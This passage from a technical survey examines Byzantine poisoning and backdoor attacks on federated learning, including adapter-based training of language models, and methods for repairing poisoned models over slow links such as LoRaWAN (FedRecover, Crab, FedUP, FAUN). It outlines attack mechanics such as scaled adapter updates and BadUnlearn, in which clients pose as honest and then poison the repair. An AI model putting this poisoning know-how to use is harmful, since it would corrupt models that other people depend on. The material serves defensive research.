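When a method compresses only the uplink, the download becomes the bottleneck. A gateway needs more than four days to broadcast the full model, so clients that can upload in 21 minutes would complete fewer than two rounds a week. Methods with small messages in both directions avoid this, but in most of them a client that misses a broadcast has to catch up before it can take part again.

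### Low-rank adapters for language models

Language models are far too large to send in full, so federated training usually leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additions called low-rank adapters. For a matrix W of the model's parameters, the adapter adds a change

ΔW = (α/q) × B × A

where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, q is the rank (the narrow dimension), and α is a fixed scale. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and q is 8, the client sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Both the upload and the download shrink, because the server also has to send only the adapters.

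Aggregation rules can go wrong if the server compares A and B separately. For example, if both matrices are single numbers and we ignore the scale, the change to the model is their product. One honest client sends A = 1 and B = 1, and another sends A = −1 and B = −1. Both updates produce a change of 1, but their entries have opposite signs, so averaging A and B separately gives a change of 0. Clipping has a similar weakness, because an attacker who multiplies both A and B by 10 makes the change 100 times as large.

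The server can multiply each client's A and B before it compares clients. But if it averages ten clients' changes of rank 8, the result can have a rank of up to 80, and an exact download would be up to ten times as large. Alternatively, the server can give all clients the same fixed A and let them train only B. This halves the upload and makes the messages directly comparable, much as a shared choice of entries does in RoSDHB, but it restricts what the adapters can learn.

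Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose HMP-GAE, a filter for adapters, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*. They assume that attackers keep their adapters close to the current global ones. The server treats each client's adapter update as a point in a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. A neural network passes information along these links, compares the updates with one another and with earlier versions of the model, and reduces the weight of those that don't fit.

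HMP-GAE improved accuracy by only 1.21% over existing defences in tests where versions of the language models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 sorted news articles and questions by topic. Semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its answers, fell by 44%, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, fell by 13%.

Adapters make federated language models practical over mobile networks, but not over LoRaWAN. With 50 matrices of the size in the example, an update is 3.2 MB. Uploading it takes under two minutes over NB-IoT at its peak rate, but more than five days over LoRaWAN at its fastest standard rate and a 1% duty cycle. The client also has to store and run the whole language model to train the adapters, which most battery-powered sensors cannot do.

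## Repairing the global model after an attack is found

Excluding a malicious client found by a detector such as FLDetector does not repair the global model. Honest clients have already trained from the damaged model, so the attack has affected their updates too.

The server can't repair the model simply by subtracting the attacker's updates, because later honest updates may already have reversed much of their effect. Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0, its best value is 1, and honest clients move it half of the remaining distance in each round. In round 1, honest clients add 0.5 and an attacker adds 2, so the parameter becomes 2.5. The server then excludes the attacker, and two honest rounds bring the parameter to 1.75 and then 1.375. If the server now subtracts the attacker's 2, the parameter becomes −0.625, more than four times as far from its best value as before the subtraction.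 *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for classifying road conditions, nevertheless subtracts an excluded client's averaged past updates. It acknowledges that each model affects later training, but simplifies the correction for this to save computation.

The server could also continue training without the attacker, which works in the example. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, call this natural forgetting and consider it too slow once a model has converged. Faster methods are usually called federated unlearning, because they can also remove the influence of an honest client that withdraws its data. *One-Shot Federated Model Editing for Device Dynamics at the Edge* (2026) points out that most of these methods remove a client's influence only approximately.

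### What retraining from scratch assumes

Researchers usually measure these methods against retraining from scratch with the remaining clients, which has four premises:

1. The honest clients come back.
2. They still have the data they trained on.
3. They can afford every round again.
4. The repaired model reaches every device that runs the poisoned one.

A sensor that rarely connects can fail all four. If it reports once a month and the server waits for every client, 20 rounds take 20 months. If the server doesn't wait, the new model reflects less of that sensor's data than the old one did.

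The second premise fails when a sensor overwrites its memory. A sensor that takes 100 vibration readings a second, at two bytes each, fills 16 MB in about 22 hours. It can retrain on recent readings, which may be just as good for everyday vibrations. But if it recorded a rare cable fault during the original training, that recording is gone. Retraining then removes both the attack and what the model had learned about the fault.

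Whether a client can meet the third premise depends on how many rounds the repair needs. The bridge model needed about 20, or nearly 19 days under a 1% duty cycle. An owner might accept that delay after a serious attack, but probably not the roughly five years that 2,000 rounds would take at the same rate. As for the fourth premise, a device that is offline when the server finds the attack keeps using the poisoned model until it reconnects, however good the repair is.

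### How FedRecover replays the training

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, proposed that the server repeat the training mostly by itself, estimating what the honest clients would have sent. For client k in round t, the estimate is

estimated uₖ,ₜ = ūₖ,ₜ + Hₖ,ₜ (ŵₜ − w̄ₜ)

Here w̄ₜ is the global model in round t of the original training, ūₖ,ₜ is the update the client sent back, and ŵₜ is the repaired model in the same round. As in FLDetector and SecureAFL, H describes how a client's update changes with the model, but here the server compares two training runs instead of two rounds of one run.

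Suppose an honest client sends 1 − w, as in the earlier one-parameter example, so H is −1. If the poisoned model was at 3 in some round, the client sent −2. If the repaired model is at 0.5 in that round, the server estimates −2 − (0.5 − 3) = 0.5, exactly what the client would have sent.

For the 2.1 million trained parameters of the bridge model, H would have over four trillion entries, so FedRecover uses L-BFGS to approximate the effect of H from a few pairs of differences. Each pair holds the difference between the repaired and original models in one round, and the difference between the client's updates at those two models. With the default of two pairs, the server has direct evidence of how the update changes along only two directions. For all other directions, it starts from a single average rate.

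The full procedure, with its default settings, is as follows:

1. During the original training, the server stores every global model and every update.
2. After detection, it removes the malicious clients and goes back to the starting model.
3. In a warm-up of 20 rounds, the remaining clients train and send exact updates, which supply the first pairs for L-BFGS.
4. From then on, the server estimates the updates and combines them with the original aggregation rule.
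5. In every tenth round, the periodic correction, all remaining clients send exact updates and the server renews the pairs.
6. If any entry of an estimate is above a threshold, the server asks that client for an exact update. This is called abnormality fixing. In any round of the original training, at most one in a million entries of the remaining clients' updates exceeded the threshold.
7. In the last five rounds, the final tuning, all remaining clients send exact updates again.

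Cao and colleagues also bounded the distance between the repaired model and a retrained one. If both start from the same point, it is at most

ηM × (1 − qᵗ) / (1 − q), where q = √(1 − ημ)

M is the largest error of any estimate, η is the step size, and μ measures how strongly the loss function curves. After many small steps, the bound is about 2M/μ, so smaller steps do not help if the estimates are poor. The proof assumes plain averaging, detection of every malicious client, and a strongly convex loss. The last assumption rules out ordinary neural networks.

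### FedRecover's results

The main experiments used MNIST, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 2,000 rounds. They tested a backdoor and the Trim attack, Fang, Cao and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean. After repair, test errors were between 5% and 10%, depending on the aggregation rule, and the backdoor succeeded at most 1% of the time. With 40 malicious clients and the trimmed mean, a backdoor succeeded 100% of the time before repair. FedRecover and retraining both reduced this to 1%, with a test error of 7%, but FedRecover required about 88% less work from clients than retraining.

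Replaying the stored updates without correcting them produced models hardly better than guessing. The next table shows the effect of leaving out single steps when repairing models after the Trim attack. The aggregation rule is the trimmed mean where the paper names one. "Saved" is the share of exact updates that clients avoid compared with retraining.

| Version | MNIST error | MNIST saved | Purchase error | Purchase saved |
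|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7% | 88% | 13% | 86% |
| No periodic correction | 37% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
| No abnormality fixing | 26% | 89% | 14% | 88% |
| No final tuning | 9% | 88% | 18% | 86% |
| Exact rounds only, no estimates | 61% | 89% | not reported | not reported |

Periodic correction makes the biggest difference of the three optional steps, and it is also the main burden on clients. Heterogeneous data adds to that burden because more estimates look abnormal, so the server has to request exact updates more often.

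Most servers can provide the storage needed. FedRecover used at most 200 GB in these experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds of training a small image classifier. For the seven bridge clients, storing full updates and models from 2,000 rounds would take about 135 GB.

### What 222 exact rounds mean over LoRa

Across 2,000 rounds, the default settings require every remaining client to train and upload in 222 rounds: 20 for warm-up, 197 for corrections and five at the end. This total excludes any abnormality fixing.

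The following calculation is only an illustration, because it combines round counts from FedRecover's MNIST experiments with airtime from Bandaru and colleagues' bridge simulation. At a 1% duty cycle, each upload in that simulation takes about 11 hours, so the uploads for 222 rounds take about 100 days, compared with 2.5 years for all 2,000. If the gateway also keeps to 1%, the downloads roughly double both figures.

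FedRecover's saving shrinks when training is short. The bridge simulation ran for 30 rounds, of which FedRecover's defaults would require 25 to be exact. An owner could shorten the warm-up, but Cao and colleagues' results for long runs don't show how well that would work in a short one.

Retraining can even need less airtime than FedRecover. In the MNIST experiments, clients trained on one small batch per round. When Cao and colleagues raised this to 50 batches, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation. That is a poor trade-off for a phone on Wi-Fi, but a LoRa sensor may have plenty of time to compute between transmissions, if its battery allows it.

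For sensors that rarely connect, the limit is the wait between contacts, not airtime. If each exact round must include clients that report monthly, 222 rounds take 18.5 years.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* repairs only the window of rounds marked as compromised, which reduces the work if the server finds the attack soon. Clients still send exact updates at the start of the repair, at regular intervals and at the end. When devices connect intermittently, even a window of few rounds may last months.

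### Estimates from sparse, changed or compressed histories

Cao and colleagues describe FedRecover for clients that take part in every round, and say that it also works when the server selects only some of them. In that case, the server can replay each round with the same clients, minus the malicious ones. But it can form a pair for L-BFGS only for a round in which the client also took part originally. It still needs two exact updates from a client to form two pairs, so a sensor that reports twice a year needs a year to supply them.

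Overwriting a client's old readings causes a different error. Suppose the old readings fit best at w = 1 and the new ones at w = 2, so that the client used to send 1 − w and now sends 2 − w. In one round of the original training, the model was at 2 and the client sent −1. In the repair, the model is at 1.9 and the client sends 0.1. The update has risen by 1.1 while the model has fallen by 0.1, so the server estimates H as −11 instead of −1. The error is largest when the two models are close together, as they are when the server collects its first pairs at the start of the repair. Abnormality fixing would catch some of the resulting estimates, but each correction requires another upload from the client.

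Still, the stored updates contain information that retraining can't recover, because the sensor has since deleted the readings it used to compute them. A good estimate based on them could preserve what the model learned from a rare fault, even if no device still has the recording.

Compression distorts the pairs much as changed data does. Suppose a client sends only the larger of two entries. At the original model it computed (1, 0.9) and sent (1, 0). At the repaired model it computes (0.95, 1) and sends (0, 1). The true difference is (−0.05, 0.1), but the server calculates (−1, 1), which is almost 13 times as long. The bridge clients send only one entry in 1,000, so such switches in which entries are sent would be common. With a method like Byz-EF21, the server could store its full-length estimate of each client's gradient instead of the sparse messages, but that estimate lags behind the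 real gradient.

The bridge simulation also used SCAFFOLD, a training method in which the server and each client keep correction terms that offset differences between clients' data. A client's update then depends on these terms as well as the model, but FedRecover's formula does not include them. Malicious updates also influence the server's term, so the server and clients would have to reset their terms before a repair.

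### Crab

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, reduce both the stored history and the number of rounds to repeat. Their method, Crab, works as follows:

1. During training, the server keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most. In each of these, it keeps the 70% of updates that point most nearly in the direction of the combined update. It therefore stores about 42% of all updates.
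2. After detection, it adds up how much the malicious clients changed the stored rounds. It goes back to the latest model for which this total is at most 30% of the honest clients' accumulated influence.
3. For each stored round after that point, the honest clients train again. The server takes the direction of each new update and gives it the length of the old one.

If the start of the attack is known, the obvious repair is to roll back to an earlier model. It usually isn't known, so Crab's second step looks for a model with little damage rather than none. In tests with 20 clients and 40 rounds, Crab rolled back to a model from between the fifth and seventh rounds when few clients were malicious, and from the second or third when half were.

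When half the clients planted a backdoor, Crab raised accuracy on MNIST from 46.7% to 88.1%, while retraining reached 93.3%. The attack success rate fell to about 10%, roughly what a clean model would show when the test includes the target class.

The way Crab chooses which updates to keep could weaken both repair and security. A sensor with data on a rare fault sends updates that point in an unusual direction, so the server is likely to discard them from its history. The server also discards an attacker's update if it is small and points away from the average. Crab then counts that attacker's influence as zero, although the update did change the model, and may roll back to a model that already contains the backdoor.

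### FedUP

FedUP needs no long history. It uses only the models that clients sent in the last round before the repair:

1. The server averages the honest clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models.
2. For each weight, it squares the difference between the two averages and multiplies it by the weight's value in the global model.
3. In each fully connected or convolutional layer, it takes the weights with the highest scores and sets them to zero in the average of the honest models. Romandini and colleagues suggest about 10% of the weights if clients hold similar data and 5% if they don't.
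4. The honest clients train for a few more rounds to restore accuracy.

The FedUP tests used five to 20 clients, up to 45% of them malicious. FedUP needed one to four recovery rounds, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining. In one CIFAR-10 test with ten clients, four of them malicious, a single recovery round reduced a backdoor's success rate from 89% to 2%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 75% to 73%. The paper calculates an upper limit on recovery rounds by multiplying the number of retraining rounds by the share of weights set to zero, and states that this limit always held. In the hardest case the limit is 75 × 3%, or three rounds after rounding up, but FedUP needed four.

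The bridge clients would need under two days of uploading to complete four rounds, so FedUP looks well suited to slow links. But in these tests, the server always detected the malicious clients during a round when they were attacking. If an attacker attacks once and then sends honest updates for a month, its last model contains little trace of the attack. A network that receives eight updates per round may not have a recent model from the attacker.

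FedUP can also erase rare knowledge. If malicious clients have no data on a certain fault, the weights for that fault may differ strongly between the two averages, and the server sets them to zero. They can be restored only if a sensor that still has the relevant data connects during the recovery rounds.

An attacker could try to stop training by triggering repeated repairs, so FedUP can require a minimum number of rounds between them, for example ten. In the bridge network, ten rounds take over nine days if the gateway keeps to a 1% duty cycle.

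### FAUN

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, also start from the poisoned model. Their method, FAUN, averages each malicious client's last ten updates to estimate the direction in which that client was pushing the model. The server then looks for a small change to this average that would do the most damage on a clean proxy dataset, a few examples that stand in for the clients' data. It removes the resulting direction from the model in each of the first ten repair rounds, while honest clients continue to train. The honest clients then train for another 40 rounds without this removal step.

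The paper's formula subtracts this direction, and its training step also subtracts updates, so applying the formula as written would repeat the attack instead of reversing it. The description makes the intention clear, but anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

With 20 clients, six of them malicious, FAUN raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after the Trim attack from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining. It also reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 0.5% on MNIST and from 44.2% to 2.7% on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic.

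FAUN assumes that a malicious client pushes in a consistent direction and was still doing so shortly before detection. If the client had started behaving honestly again, its last ten updates would contain useful training, and removing them would harm the model. Like FLTrust's reference data, the proxy data has to resemble the clients' data.

### How the repairs compare

Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on MNIST after the Trim attack, in a training run of 200 rounds. The next table lists the methods' accuracies and the number of rounds in which clients must train. The round counts for FedRecover and Crab come from the default settings, and the upload times assume 11 hours per round, as in the bridge simulation. FedUP was not in this comparison, so its row uses the round count from its own tests.

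| Method | What the server stores | Client rounds | Upload time | Clean data needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing | 200 | 91 days | None | 97.8% |
| FedRecover | All models and updates | At least 42 | 19 days | None | 92.7% |
| Crab | 60% of models, 42% of updates | Up to 120 | 55 days | None | 93.6% |
| FedUP | Models from the last round | 1 to 4 | Up to 2 days | None | Not tested |
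| FAUN | Last ten updates of each client | 50 | 23 days | Small proxy dataset | 96.3% |

FAUN uses only the malicious clients' updates, but the server cannot identify those clients in advance, so it has to keep recent updates from every client.

Zhao and colleagues present FAUN as much more efficient than FedRecover because it took 50 rounds and 124 seconds, compared with FedRecover's 200 rounds and 790 seconds. But in most of FedRecover's rounds, only the server has work to do. A client with a slow radio communicates slightly less in FedRecover's 42 exact rounds than in FAUN's 50 rounds, unless abnormality fixing adds many more exact rounds.

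FedRecover was also less accurate here than in its own paper, where it nearly matched retraining. Jiang and colleagues found it unstable. In both comparisons, clients made five passes over their data or trained for five local rounds before sending an update, whereas clients in Cao and colleagues' FedRecover paper used a single batch. An update that sums many steps depends on the model in a more complicated way than a single gradient does, so it is probably harder to estimate. This matters on slow links, where clients need to train as much as possible between uploads.

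If hardly any clients can return, the server may have to repair the model alone. Cao and colleagues tried fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data held by the server. On MNIST, this took about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover, and the error was much higher when the server's data had a different mix of classes from the clients' data.

Another option is to limit the repair to part of the network. According to the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), dividing clients into separate groups saves airtime because only the affected group has to retrain. That works well if an attacker controls one gateway's sensors. But if 24 malicious sensors are scattered at random among 240, and the server divides them all into ten equal groups, an average of more than nine groups will contain at least one malicious sensor.

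### Attacks on the repair itself

All of these methods except fine-tuning at the server use new updates from the remaining clients, and some of those clients may be malicious. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called BadUnlearn that exploits this. Some malicious clients behave honestly during the original training, so the server has no reason to remove them. When the repair begins, they send updates designed to move the new model back towards the poisoned one. Each attacker starts from the poisoned model's parameters, shifts each one towards zero by the same amount, and adjusts that amount to suit the server's aggregation rule.

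In the main test on MNIST, the server removed 20 of 100 clients after an attack, and a fifth of the remaining 80 then attacked the repair. The table shows test errors after a Trim attack on the original training. Wang and colleagues' proposed defence, UnlearnGuard, has two versions.

| Aggregation rule | FedRecover, repair not attacked | FedRecover, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard-Dist, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard-Dir, BadUnlearn |
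|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 11% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 15% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

When FedRecover used plain averaging to repair a model after a backdoor attack, the backdoor still had a 98% success rate under BadUnlearn. When FedRecover used the median or trimmed mean instead, the rate was at most 3%. Attackers who did not know the aggregation rule reduced accuracy almost as much as those who did.

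Cao and colleagues had argued that undetected attackers matter little because they can act only in the few exact rounds. Their tests and those of Wang and colleagues supported this for the Trim attack. BadUnlearn is more effective because it targets the repair. False updates in the exact rounds also enter the L-BFGS pairs, so they can distort the server's estimates for those clients in the rounds between. Retraining doesn't use such estimates, but it lets an undetected attacker send a poisoned update in every round.

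UnlearnGuard also stores the full history, up to 200 GB in the tests, and estimates updates as FedRecover does. After five rounds of exact updates, the server asks a client for another only if the estimate fails a check. UnlearnGuard-Dist compares the estimate with the client's stored updates from the last few rounds. The estimate passes if it is no farther from any of those updates than the two most distant of them are from each other.

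UnlearnGuard-Dir is also meant to check an estimate's direction, and it rescales the estimate to the median length of the stored updates. But its published condition accepts an estimate if the estimate's highest cosine similarity to any stored update is *no higher* than the highest similarity among the stored updates, so an estimate pointing the opposite way to all of them would pass. The good results may therefore come from the rescaling, or from giving attackers fewer chances to send anything, rather than from the direction check.

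A method that needs few exact updates would also suit slow links. The bridge clients take about 2.3 days to upload five rounds. However, Wang and colleagues do not report how often the checks failed and clients had to send more. FedRecover did badly without periodic correction, so there could be many additional requests. The checks also need several recent updates from each client, which a sensor that reports twice a year does not have.

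### Getting the repaired model to absent devices

A repair protects a device only once the new model arrives. Singh and Borkotoky (2026), in *Accelerating Update Broadcasts Over LoRaWAN Downlink via D2D Cooperation*, calculated that broadcasting a 10 kB update at the slowest LoRaWAN rate needs 560 seconds of airtime, which takes about 15 hours at a 1% duty cycle. In their simulation, which included lost frames, a device at the edge of a 1 km-radius network waited 42 hours.

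Their remedy is to have devices pass the update to one another. The gateway sends an endless series of coded fragments, and a device that has collected enough to rebuild the update broadcasts 10 to 25 fragments of its own. Neighbours can combine fragments from any sender. With 400 devices, this cut the wait at the edge from 42 hours to 45 minutes, and the energy an edge device needed from 89.7 to 13.7 joules. The benefit shrinks below about 30 devices per square kilometre, so the sensors in the bridge simulation, at about nine per square kilometre, would gain less. Devices must also be awake to receive the fragments, so Class A devices have to switch to Class B or C during the transfer.

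The size of the download depends on the method of repair. Retraining and FedRecover rebuild the model from its starting point, so nearly every trained parameter may differ from the poisoned version. The bridge model would then need a full download, which takes more than four days. FedUP's first step changes far fewer parameters. A list of 5% of the bridge model's parameters compresses to about 75 kB, which takes about an hour to send. The device also needs the honest changes from that round and the recovery rounds, and must already have the latest poisoned model. If the server rolls back to a model the device has kept, it only has to send the version number.

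The server can at least warn devices before the repair is finished. A message that withdraws a model by its version number fits in a single LoRaWAN frame, and even a Class A device can receive it after its next transmission. The device could then return to an older model, or send its readings without classifying them.

This does not help a device that is completely out of contact. The owner could give every model an expiry date, after which the device falls back to a simple fixed rule, such as an alarm when vibration exceeds a set level. If each model expired 30 days after its release, no device would use a poisoned one for longer than that. But a sensor that reports twice a year would spend about five months of every six without a learned model, even if nobody attacked the network.
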